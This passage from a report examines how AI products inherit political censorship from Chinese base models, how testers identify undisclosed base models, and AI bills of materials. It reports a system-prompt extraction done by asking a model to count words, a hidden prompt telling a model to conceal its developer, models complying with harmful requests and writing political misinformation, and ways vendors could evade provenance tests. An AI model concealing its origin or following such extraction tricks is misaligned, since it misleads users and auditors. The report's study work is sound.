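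Cursor's training was of that kind. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining to improve the model's coding ability, then large-scale reinforcement learning on programming. Composer 2 may well have kept the tendency to drift into Party messaging that CEIAS found in Kimi K2.5. That tendency may also have weakened, since Casademunt and colleagues made Qwen more truthful about China by training it on ordinary, unrelated conversations. Fynn's discovery shows where the weights came from, but someone would have to put CEIAS's questions to both models to learn what political behaviour came with them.

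### When politics matters in a narrow task

Cursor's customers could reasonably wonder why a model's political values and censorship should concern them, since few people ask a code editor about Taiwan. Airbnb's customers could wonder the same. The company's customer service agent uses 13 models, including Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*. This became known because Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, publicly praised Qwen as fast and cheap. Uber reportedly uses Qwen as well.

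In April 2026, two US House committees opened an investigation into Airbnb and Anysphere. *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) presents the companies' use of Chinese models as a threat to critical infrastructure. The letter to Airbnb (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) warns that American developers may be "unwittingly laundering Chinese government information controls".

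It gives no example of a censored answer from Airbnb's agent. Censorship is the first risk it names, but none of its eight requests is specifically for tests of political answers. The requests concern the models in use, security reviews, data flows and the origin of the training data. Chesky has since said that Chinese companies have no access to any data, which addresses only the privacy concern. By the end of July, the committees were reporting productive discussions with both companies and had sent similar questions to DoorDash, according to House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

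A model's political values matter in a product like Airbnb's if the work leads to a sensitive subject and the model writes its own text. When CEIAS asked Qwen 3.5 about Taiwanese food, its answer began by claiming that Taiwan is part of China. A customer service agent built on Qwen could do the same if a guest asked about restaurants near a flat in Taipei. If Airbnb used Qwen only to sort messages into "refund" and "change of dates", no such claim could reach the guest. Airbnb can also send different requests to different models, so Qwen may never receive such a question.

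The danger is greater in tasks that call for judgement. Cyril Gorlla of CTGT told Semafor that financial firms worry about how a model with Chinese censorship would describe risk in China's property sector. An assessment that was slightly too optimistic could cost them money.

Political training might affect work with no political content. The committees' letter cites November 2025 research by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek wrote less secure code when prompts contained terms the Party considers sensitive. For a coding assistant, this would matter more than any answer about history, since a customer might use such a term in a project's name or description. The letter also claims that Qwen must have "identical structural vulnerabilities" because Alibaba is subject to the same rules. That doesn't follow, since Chinese models differ widely under those rules.

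### A test of a whole system at the UN

A company may also think its product is narrower than it is. In *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested a system that the UN's computing centre, UNICC, planned to release to the public. The system is built on Apertus, an open-weight model from Switzerland, and answers questions using World Bank documents that a search tool finds and adds to the prompt. For comparison, they ran OpenAI's GPT-5 with the same search tool and prompts.

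| Test | Apertus system | GPT-5 system |
|---|---|---|
| Declined or asked for clarification on 200 trivia questions | 35.0% | 86.5% |
| Did so on 496 relevant questions that the documents can't answer | 22.6% | 72.2% |
| Complied with 320 harmful requests, by the test's own judge | 2.2% | 0% |
| The same answers, by a second judge | 12.8% | 0.3% |

UNICC's specification required the system to decline questions outside its documents, but the system answered 130 of 200 trivia questions. A travel company's agent with the same weakness would answer questions about Xinjiang, and the political values of its base model would then matter. Testing only the agent's intended tasks would not reveal this weakness.

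The harmful requests show why results for a base model don't carry over to a product. In published tests, Apertus alone complied with 31.9 per cent of such requests. Its developers deliberately leave much of the defence against manipulation to whoever deploys the model, so UNICC had to add its own safeguards. Measured with the same judge, the rate for the finished system was 2.2 per cent. The improvement is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the judge failed on 47.5 per cent of the finished system's answers, mostly long ones. The 2.2 per cent is 7 out of all 320 answers, which counts each of the judge's failures as a harmless answer. Excluding those failures, the rate is 7 out of 168, or 4.2 per cent, and the second judge's figure is higher still.

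Of the seven answers that the first judge flagged, two were clear failures, in which Apertus began to write political misinformation about real people. GPT-5 refused the same two requests. But it also showed a behaviour that came from its developer, returning an empty reply to 28.8 per cent of the prompts in another set of harmful requests. An organisation that builds on GPT-5 would have to decide what its users see instead of an answer.

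The researchers also wrote questions that begin with a false claim, in the form "Given that X, why Y?", and framed each claim once from the left and once from the right. The Apertus system accepted 92.7 per cent of the false claims. It may not have recognised many of them as false. But even when it answered the true version of a question correctly, it accepted the false version 53 per cent of the time. It showed no significant preference for left or right.

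A system can therefore have no detectable lean of its own and still repeat the user's. This complicates tests of inherited politics, because many of their questions contain a claim. NurAI's balanced answer about Taiwan "as its own country" might reflect its training or only the question's wording. A tester can check by also asking each question with the opposite claim. Trying both versions on the base model alone, then on the finished product with its search tool on and off, would show how much of the slant comes from the weights and how much from the retrieved documents.

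## Ways to identify an undisclosed base model

Cursor's customers learned that Composer 2 came from Kimi because a user saw a model's name in the editor's network traffic. Most products don't reveal a name this way. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face documented no parent, and the platform doesn't verify the entries that exist. Outsiders can still test where a model came from, but how much a test can establish depends mainly on whether they have the model's weights or can only send it questions.

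### Comparing weights

Developers start training a model from random numbers, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether two models share that starting point. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose results feed into the next layer. Their order is arbitrary, because reordering them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. If two models started from separate random numbers, unit 7 in one is as likely to resemble unit 5,000 in the other as unit 7. The test pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model, then measures how well their positions agree. Fine-tuning adjusts the units without reordering them, so the positions in a fine-tuned model and its base should nearly all match.

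Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture. They identified all 69 related pairs, each with a probability of coincidence below 10⁻³⁰⁰. They did not falsely match two models that had been trained on the same data but started from different random numbers. The related models included Llemma, which was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of its original training. Traces of the base model therefore remain after far more training than most product companies could afford.

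A developer could defeat this test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that aligns the units first. It withstood shuffling and the retraining of single layers, but it doesn't give an exact probability of error.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares model weights by reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading the full 15 gigabytes or so. They compared 15 published models with eight possible bases. The tool identified the correct base for all 13 models whose base was among the eight, and it made no false matches in the 107 unrelated pairs. Because they tested only 107 such pairs, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

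The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model, which is made by averaging the weights of several others. If each weight is 0.7 times the weight in one parent plus 0.3 times the weight in another, a sample of weights is enough to recover those proportions. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. Merging therefore does little to hide the parent models from a tester who has their weights.

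A similarity score is harder to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated models are. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model came from Qwen. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until they saw it beside the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. A score so far above that range makes derivation plausible, but no neutral party reran the analysis during the dispute.

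Weights may also show who made a model that has no published base. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared how the overall size of the weights changes from layer to layer in more than 110 pairs of models. Their method was better than earlier ones at distinguishing models of different sizes in one company's series from unrelated models.

None of these methods can detect distillation, which copies no weights. Zhu and colleagues define a student and its teacher as independent if their weights started from different random numbers. A weight test on the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 would correctly identify Llama as the base, but it would not detect R1, the probable source of the model's political refusals.

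### A statistical test that needs only answers

Outsiders can see only the answers that most commercial products give. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. The tester sends the same random scraps of text to the suspect model, the candidate base and several control models that the suspect can't have come from, then records the first token each model adds to each scrap. Scraps like "To be or not to" are avoided because almost any model would continue them the same way.

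The statistic is the share of prompts on which two models give the same token:

μ = matching prompts ÷ all prompts

No fixed value of μ shows derivation, since unrelated models also agree some of the time. The control models set the threshold. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the candidate no more often than with that control. The tester tries to reject it by comparing the two rates:

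z = (μ − μᵢ) ÷ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ T)

Here μᵢ is the suspect's agreement with control i, p is the average of the two rates, and T is the number of prompts.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 40 per cent of 1,000 prompts, and with three controls on 25, 31 and 36 per cent. The values of z are 7.2, 4.2 and 1.8. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, is practically zero for the first control, about 0.00001 for the second and 0.033 for the third.

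Running several tests makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm-Bonferroni correction. With three controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 ÷ 3, the next at most 0.05 ÷ 2, and the largest at most 0.05. All three pass, so the tester concludes that the suspect came from the candidate. If the third control had agreed on 37 per cent of the prompts, its p-value would have been 0.084, and the tester could not have drawn a conclusion.

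Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections totaling more than 600 models. In the table, precision is the share of positive results that were correct, and recall is the share of actual derivatives that the test found.

| Prompts per model | Precision, 1–4 billion parameters | Recall, 1–4 billion parameters | Precision, under 1 billion | Recall, under 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
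| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts uncovers more derivatives but also produces more false accusations, because the test detects unusual similarity, which can have causes other than derivation. With enough prompts, it picks up the slight resemblance between two models trained on similar data. The 0.05 threshold therefore doesn't mean a 5 per cent risk of accusing an innocent developer.

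The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 per cent for the larger models and below 10 per cent for the smaller ones. These error rates may not hold for the many products that use models far larger than 4 billion parameters.

A tester can also use a method that produces a list of possible relatives instead of a single parent. In an example from *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), two of 50 candidates were true relatives. The method's lists contained both 96 per cent of the time and averaged 2.1 names.

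### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47. Bruckner put ten such requests to 165 models in four languages, for less than $35. Investigators can use the answers to check whether a service runs the model it claims to run. When the test is set so that false alarms and missed substitutions are equally common, each error rate is 7.3 per cent.

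In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models by their answers to everyday requests such as "Name a smell". A model that answers "petrichor" when most answer "lavender" tends to give the same answer again. Forty answers identified the exact model out of 94 in 92.5 per cent of cases. Giving the model a persona called Ava in the system prompt lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points. Parikh then checked 96 commercial services, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One of the other four was serving Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

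The 92.5 per cent figure is for recognising an unmodified model that is already on the list. Finding the base of a derivative is harder, because further training has changed the answers. Bruckner's test of model families, which comes closer to that task, assigned 59.5 per cent of models to the right family, against 18.4 per cent by chance. It correctly placed Cogito v2.1, which was built from DeepSeek-V3, near DeepSeek's models. But one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, a documented derivative of Llama 3.3, looked more like Qwen than like any Llama model. Bruckner attributes this to heavy post-training that overwrote the traces of Llama. If Nvidia used answers written by Qwen in that training, the test may have detected Qwen's influence rather than the base model.

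Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model and doesn't name a base, but two tests link it closely to Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. In Bruckner's test, the distance between the two models was 0.141, while two samples from the same model typically differ by 0.140. Parikh used different questions and found that each model was the other's closest match. Together, these results are strong evidence of a close connection, although, as Parikh cautions, they don't prove that Palmyra X5 was derived from Qwen3. Writer has disclosed that it built the successor, Palmyra x6, on Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

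### Token counts and the Ox Alpha case

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model reads it, and different companies' tokenizers cut in different places. Most services charge by the token and report the count for each request, so a tester can compare tokenizers without seeing them. If two models use the same tokenizer, their counts for the same text should be equal, or differ by a constant amount if one service adds hidden instructions.

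Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, used 30 texts to test whether comparing token counts can identify related models. In a first set of 12 pairs of models, the counts separated all the related pairs from the unrelated ones. In a second set of 12, only six pairs gave usable counts. The method recognised two of the four related pairs, missing pairs of Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek V4 models, and made no false match in the two unrelated pairs. A difference in counts therefore doesn't rule out a relationship. Matching counts show that two models share a tokenizer, but a company can also use an existing tokenizer to train a new model from scratch.

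Researchers tested these methods publicly on an anonymous model called Ox Alpha. It appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026, free of charge, and was soon used more than twice as much as DeepSeek's model. Li (李) reports in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型* that an independent researcher, Ben Davis, published tests a day later that pointed to Zhipu. CTGT published its own audit on 24 August, and The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* describes the findings. Some of the clues are much stronger than others.

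| Clue | Found by | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts matched the GLM-5 series on 11 of 11 probes, including Thai, Korean and emoji | CTGT | Strong for the tokenizer, but another company's derivative of GLM would match too |
| Counts for 25 prompts matched GLM-5.3, apart from a constant 75 extra tokens | Davis | The same, with more prompts |
| Four test videos used exactly as many tokens as on GLM-5V-Turbo | Davis | Strong, since Qwen, MiMo and an older GLM model all gave different counts |
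| The same distinctive error message as GLM models on Zhipu's servers | CTGT | Strong for who runs the server, weaker for who trained the model |
| Temperature, the setting for randomness, limited to 1.0 | CTGT | Weak, since it excludes some companies but a host can choose the limit |
| Reasoning that users can't switch off | CTGT | Weak, since other companies' models share this |
| Official Party phrasing at the start of 5 of 76 sensitive answers | CTGT | Weak, since such phrasing is common in Chinese training data |

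Together, the token counts and the error message were good evidence that the model was Zhipu's, and Davis claimed to be 99 per cent sure. Zhipu confirmed this on 26 August. It launched the model as GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). Chen later compared GLM-5.3-Flash with GLM-5.2, and the two matched perfectly in all three runs.

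This was a fairly easy case, because Zhipu had already released several closely related models with the same tokenizer. In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, an investigation of an earlier anonymous model, davedean (2026) noted that token counts identify a family of tokenizers but couldn't distinguish one new GLM version from another. They would be even less useful if a company had fine-tuned GLM without disclosing it, since the counts would point to Zhipu without showing that anyone else was involved.

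### Why refusals are weak evidence of origin

CTGT also tested Ox Alpha for censorship with matched pairs of questions. On Xinjiang and Taiwan, the subjects that Western audits most often cover, it answered like an American model, so an auditor who asked the usual questions might have concluded that it wasn't Chinese. But on Xi Jinping and the legitimacy of Party rule, CTGT could not distinguish it statistically from DeepSeek V4 Flash, the most censored model CTGT had tested. Seven topics accounted for almost all of Ox Alpha's censorship score, whereas DeepSeek's model slants its answers on nearly every subject. Ox Alpha also declined a question about Liu Xiaobo and then answered it in full under identical settings.

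Refusals are weak evidence of a base model's origin, because they vary among models from the same country and can look similar in models from elsewhere. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked four models about Tiananmen Square in Chinese. One repeated propaganda, one gave the facts, one invented an answer and one deflected.

American models also refuse to criticise some governments. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, tested ten models from six companies, of which only DeepSeek is Chinese. Fortune (2026) reports that the models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, and 14 per cent for five freer countries. A product that refuses to criticise Beijing could therefore be built on an American model.

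Neither the absence nor the presence of refusals reliably identifies a base model. R1 1776 was built from R1's weights but gave no censored answers in Naseh and colleagues' English test, and CTGT's GPT-OSS student model showed no sign of DeepSeek's censorship. A host can also add its own refusals, as Krutrim did for questions about Modi.

Refusals may be more useful to someone who has the model's weights. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing the internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, instead of comparing which questions models decline. Two models could share that internal pattern and still refuse different requests.

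### False identities and evasion

Asking a model who made it is the easiest test and one of the least reliable. Ox Alpha's hidden system prompt instructed it to describe its developer as "an undisclosed organization". DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* reports that the site's researchers obtained this prompt by asking the model to count the words in the previous message. With punctuation, the prompt's 56 words would come to roughly the 75 extra tokens Davis had measured.

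A model's answers about its own identity are stronger evidence when the seller had no reason to put them there, as when the output of ABEJA's model named Alibaba Cloud. Parikh found a service that was advertised as Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers identified it as Gemma 4 and its token counts matched Gemma 4 too. Even then, the name may be wrong, because a model trained on another model's answers may have learned that model's name from them.

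Most of the tests assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. Nikolić and colleagues say so, as does *Stemma* (2026), which describes a test that needs the base model's token probabilities but only text from the suspect. Chen points out that a company could rewrite the token counts it reports. It could also recognise a published set of test questions and send them to a different model. Bruckner's answer is to reword the questions for each audit. *READER* (2026) avoids fixed questions by trying to identify the source of ordinary exchanges with AI agents from a list of 100 candidates. These countermeasures make cheating harder, but a company that controls the server can still interfere with every answer the tester sees.

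### Checking a developer's declaration

Checking a named base model is easier than finding an unnamed one. When Nikolić and colleagues gave their test a specific parent model to check, precision was close to 100 per cent and recall stayed about the same. The test would still fail to confirm up to a fifth of true declarations, so a negative result shouldn't count as proof of a lie.

False alarms become a problem when an auditor checks many products and most developers are honest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 products name the wrong base, and the auditor uses Bruckner's test with its 7.3 per cent error rates. The auditor would catch about 19 of the 20 but also flag about 72 of the 980 products that name the right base, so roughly four in five flags would be wrong. The real proportion would probably be higher, because Bruckner measured those error rates on models that had not been trained further.

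An auditor can use query tests to decide which products to examine more closely. The auditor could then ask the developer for the product's model weights, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and compare them with those of the declared base model. That comparison could settle most disputes about fine-tuned or merged models, provided the developer hands over the weights the product uses. The auditor could check this by running the supplied model and comparing its answers with the product's.

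A claim to have trained a model from scratch is harder to verify, because the auditor can compare the model only with base models whose weights are available. An unpublished base model, or one missing from the database, would go unnoticed. The auditor would also have to ask about teacher models, since a developer could leave one out of the declaration and still pass every weight test.

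## What an AI bill of materials would reveal

Auditors can check a base model more easily once the developer has named it. Software companies can already list a product's components in a standard machine-readable format, the software bill of materials (SBOM), which security agencies and standards groups have extended to AI. A full AI bill of materials would list the base model a product started from, and could include other models used to generate its training data. Buyers would learn little from it about how the product answers political questions unless someone attached test results.

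### What an SBOM lists

Most programs contain a lot of code that other people wrote. A hotel's booking website may include hundreds of outside packages, many of which include further packages, and the hotel may not know their names. If someone finds a security flaw in a small package for compressing files, the hotel has to work out whether its website contains that package. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages in the website, so the hotel can search it for the flawed one.

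OMG, a consortium that writes software standards, traces the idea to attempts in 2013 and 2014 to require such lists in the car and healthcare industries. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration began a wider effort in 2018 and published a first set of minimum contents in 2021. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced that set.

The new version, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), has 17 fields. Nine describe the list itself, such as its author, date and digital signature. The other eight describe each component: its producer, name, version, identifiers, licence, relationship to other components, hash, and the method used to compute the hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single byte of the file changes the code. CISA also wants authors who leave a field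 empty to say whether they don't know the information or are withholding it.

The evidence that SBOMs are complete and widely used is mixed. CISA reports growing adoption and better data, and thinks recipients can now expect the data to be accurate, but it gives no figures. It also suggests scanning finished software for components missing from the list, so buyers evidently can't assume the list is complete. But *TAIBOM*, a paper by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues for an October 2025 workshop, describes the lack of mature tools for producing and using SBOMs as a significant gap. It cites earlier studies, some from 2023, so the tools may have improved since.

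### Extending the list to AI

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA argued in 2023 that AI models and their data belong in software bills of materials because AI is software. But a list designed for code can miss a base model. CISA's 2026 document defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. A fine-tuned model doesn't need its base model to operate, because it has its own altered copy of the weights. A supplier that fine-tuned Qwen could therefore follow the definition exactly without listing Qwen. CISA suggests recording copied and edited code as a dependency, and a company could treat copied weights the same way. The document adds no AI fields because CISA and the other G7 cybersecurity agencies had already listed them separately.

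The two widely used SBOM formats now have such fields. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3, and ISO's draft standard for SPDX includes both. SPDX's *RelationshipType* page lists the ways one item can relate to another. A supplier can record that its model is a "descendantOf" another model, that it was "trainedOn" a dataset, or that a model "generates" a dataset.

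All of these are optional. The conformance rules on SPDX's *AI* page require only two statements about each model's licence, and those on its *Dataset* page also cover licences. A supplier can describe fine-tuning in SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* field, but that field is free text, which is harder for a program to search reliably. The SPDX AI Working Group's minimal sample record, for a program that detects sentiment in text, includes the program's energy use and an accuracy score but no parent model or training data.

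CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, has a "pedigree" field for a model's ancestors. Each ancestor can have its own record, so a reader can trace the model's lineage. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, explains this field and others for datasets, test scores, limitations and prompt templates.

The guide's main example is Alibaba's Qwen-7B, and the guide's sample records show how easy it is to make errors. One lists Qwen-7B's score on a knowledge test as 58.2 per cent, with a confidence interval of 94.28 to 95.72. Another gives two different datasets the same name. A program that checks only the format would probably accept both records. The sample pedigree also names a Llama model as the ancestor but not the exact revision.

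### The G7 list

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries first published a general outline, BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), then a detailed list in May 2026. The list is voluntary, and the French agency ANSSI says in its 13 May notice, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), that the list will probably need adapting as AI develops.

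The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lists 50 elements, in seven groups, that a supplier would provide in addition to an ordinary SBOM. The table covers the elements most relevant to inheritance.

| Subject | Elements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, properties, input-output properties, training properties, licence, external references | Which model the product uses and who made it |
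| Parent models | No separate element; "lineage" is an example under model description | Models used for fine-tuning or distillation, and known derivatives |
| Datasets | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship, licence | Sources, collection, filtering and labelling; for synthetic data, the methods used to create it |
| Training | Model training properties | Techniques used in pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
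| The whole system | Components, data flow and seven others | Other software, outside services and web search |

The G7's producer element can hold several names, including the companies that did the pretraining, post-training and fine-tuning. This suits derivative models much better than CISA's general rules, which allow only one producer per component. But the parent model appears only in the examples, which the working group calls illustrative. A supplier could fill in the element by describing its model's purpose and known weaknesses while leaving out the lineage.

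### A record for an invented assistant

Suppose that Tarnholt, an invented Danish company, sells hotels a customer-service assistant called Maren. Tarnholt started from the chat version of Qwen3-8B. It fine-tuned the model on 9,000 conversations that its staff wrote and 6,000 that DeepSeek V4 Flash generated, then compressed the weights to 8 bits. The system prompt tells Maren to reply in the guest's language and avoid politics. A careful supplier might fill in the G7 list like this:

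| Part of the product | G7 element | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | System name and components | Maren 2.1: one language model, a search tool for hotel pages, chat software |
| Model | Model name and producer | Maren-8B; Tarnholt and Alibaba Cloud |
| Base model | Model description | Fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B, chat version, with the exact revision |
| Weights in use | Model hash value | Hash of the 8-bit file |
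| Training method | Model training properties | Supervised fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation |
| Staff conversations | Dataset provenance | 9,000 private conversations in Danish and English, written by staff |
| Generated conversations | Dataset provenance | 6,000 synthetic conversations from DeepSeek V4 Flash, using Tarnholt's prompts |
| Filter | Security controls | Blocks abusive language in questions and answers |
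| System prompt | None | No entry |

The buyer can see the most obvious route of inheritance, which is the **base weights**. "Chat version" is the most useful detail in the entry, because the evidence on Qwen2.5 suggests that Alibaba added most of the political training after pretraining. Tarnholt doesn't know the full training data Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B, so an accurate record would mark that data as unknown.

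The bill of materials would reveal little about the **fine-tuning data**. A hash identifies the file without revealing its contents, and the description "hotel conversations" would be accurate even if 15 of the 15,000 were about guests in Taipei and called Taiwan a province of China. Ten examples were enough in Naseh and colleagues' experiment on Taiwan, but the researchers didn't test a share as low as the 0.1 per cent that these 15 would make up. To check for such examples or their effects, the buyer would have to search the conversations or test the product.

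Tarnholt's wording determines whether the buyer can see the route through **data from a second model**. The G7 element covers the "methods" used to create synthetic data, so Tarnholt could write "generated with a language model and checked by staff" without naming DeepSeek. The lineage entry should include models used for distillation, but Tarnholt could argue that training on 6,000 customer-service conversations doesn't count as distillation. SPDX leaves less room for this if the supplier uses its relationships to record that DeepSeek V4 Flash generated the dataset and that Maren-8B was trained on it. A buyer's software could then find every product with DeepSeek anywhere in its training chain. But if Tarnholt had bought the conversations from a data company, it might not know which model generated them.

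The **system prompt** has no G7 element of its own. Tarnholt could list it as a system component, or use SPDX's relationship for configurations, but CISA's rules let authors leave out files that aren't code. Leaving out the prompt matters because a company can use it to add refusals overnight without changing the model. A company that wants to keep its prompt secret could publish a hash of it with each release, so that buyers would at least know when it had changed.

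The G7 list includes input and output filters as an example of security controls. Tarnholt's entry would list a filter but not the words it blocks, so the buyer couldn't tell a filter for insults from one that also blocks "Winnie the Pooh".

**Compression** is easier to track. The CycloneDX guide shows how to identify each of four compressed copies of Qwen3-8B, and each file also has its own hash. Buyers need this detail because compression brought refusals back in one version of R1 1776.

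If Maren sent guests' questions to a hosted model instead, Tarnholt wouldn't have the weights and would have to mark the hash as unknown. The host could also change the model or its filters without telling anyone. The data-flow element would still name the outside service. If Boox had published such a record and kept it up to date, its customers would have seen the switch from Microsoft's service to ByteDance's. Cursor's customers would likewise have learned about Kimi from a lineage entry when Composer 2 came out.

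### How often records name the parent

A record like Maren's depends on the supplier knowing and disclosing the facts, and many developers now leave them out. More than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent model, according to a count cited by Bin Adil and Aamir. Some of those models were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the share with a parent missing from the record is somewhat lower.

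One missing entry is enough to hide every model before it, so a product several steps away from the original model is less likely to have a complete record. If 40 per cent of models name their parent and the gaps are random, only 16 per cent of chains with two steps would be complete (0.4 × 0.4), and 6 per cent of those with three. The real gaps probably aren't random, since companies are likely to document their releases better than hobbyists do.

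A count of empty fields also doesn't show whether the filled ones are right. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a first pilot at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The team designed a detailed AI bill of materials with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. Many entries relied on statements by the model's publisher that the team couldn't verify, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to keep up at scale.

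In a second pilot, they used the form within the laboratory's own AI platform and also completed it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that was unpublished or unverified. They recommended giving a source and confidence level for each answer, and accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer. They also wanted separate forms for developers, who control the training data, and for the companies that run the model. Tarnholt is both, so it would fill in both forms, but for questions about Qwen's pretraining it could only repeat what Alibaba has published.

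### Signed records and automatic checks

Safronov and colleagues designed their Trusted AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM) to make records verifiable. The developer computes a hash for each dataset, program and set of weights, and signs it digitally. The record for the trained weights points to the signed records for the data and code that produced them, and the record for the finished system points to the weights. Anyone who has the files can recompute the hashes to check whether anything has changed.

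A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme relies on trustworthy data providers and signers. They present it as a way to detect poisoned training data, but a hash can reveal only changes made after the developer computed it. If Tarnholt's 15 conversations about Taipei were in the dataset from the start, every hash would match.

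Very large datasets create another weakness. Safronov and colleagues suggest hashing only a sample of the data when signing all of it would be impractical. If a developer hashes 1 per cent of the blocks, a change to a single block has a 99 per cent chance of going undetected.

Hashes can't confirm a base model either. Fine-tuning and compression change the weights, so Maren-8B's hash would have nothing in common with Qwen3-8B's. A buyer who doubts the lineage entry needs a comparison of the weights themselves. The signature would still prevent Tarnholt from later denying that it had named Qwen.

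TAIBOM's advantage over existing formats is probably smaller than Safronov and colleagues suggest. SPDX has separate relationships for training and test datasets, although they write that it cannot record the difference. CISA's minimum elements now include the author's signature on the whole record, but TAIBOM goes further by signing each component and linking the signatures.

Nathanson and colleagues had concluded that a list of components can't show how they interact, so in their third pilot, the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, they replaced most of the questionnaire with automatic checks that attach their results to the record. AIRS has 41 fields, including ones for file integrity, unsafe file formats and the behaviour of the running model.

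Nathanson and colleagues tried their tool on a compressed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. It blocked a file in an unsafe format and a weights file in which they had changed a single byte. It also ran the model to look for signs of contaminated training data. They treat those results as a reason to investigate further, not as certification.

AIRS lists "family confusion", the disguising of a model's lineage, among its threats. It has no check for political behaviour and leaves out system prompts and search tools. But its basic idea, testing, suits political inheritance better than listing components does, because a buyer can find out whether Maren avoids questions about Taiwan by having someone ask it.

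### Why the comparison with software flaws breaks down

An SBOM is useful largely because buyers can match it against public records of known flaws. When researchers find a flaw in a package, they can publish it under a standard identifier with the affected versions. Software can then search a buyer's SBOMs for those versions. The supplier can issue an advisory stating that its product is affected, not affected, fixed or still under investigation.

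Political behaviour has no equivalent catalogue. Researchers publish results for named models, but they use different questions, languages and judges. Two groups that tested the same model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reported very different rates. Anyone compiling a catalogue would have to explain which figure applies to a hotel assistant. They would also have to settle what counts as a flaw. That is harder for political behaviour than for security, where letting strangers read a hotel's guest records is clearly a flaw, because governments disagree about matters such as how to describe Taiwan.

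The parent model's name is also a weaker warning than the name of a software package, because fine-tuning changes the model itself. A package usually does the same thing in every program that includes it, although a flaw may be harmless if the program never uses the faulty part. All four Japanese models that Ito and Takaguchi tested would list Qwen as an ancestor, yet they kept very different amounts of its censorship. R1 1776 and India's myShakti would both list a DeepSeek model, but Perplexity had retrained R1 to make R1 1776, while myShakti's answers matched those of the original model.

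A bill of materials that lists no Chinese model doesn't show that a product is free of political slant. CISA wants SBOMs to be complete enough that buyers can rule out a software flaw if the vulnerable package isn't listed, but models from American companies can also give slanted answers. Aleph Alpha found answers that followed the Chinese Communist Party's line in a model from Nvidia, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. A hotel that rejected every product derived from a Chinese model would reject R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove censorship, and might still buy a slanted assistant.

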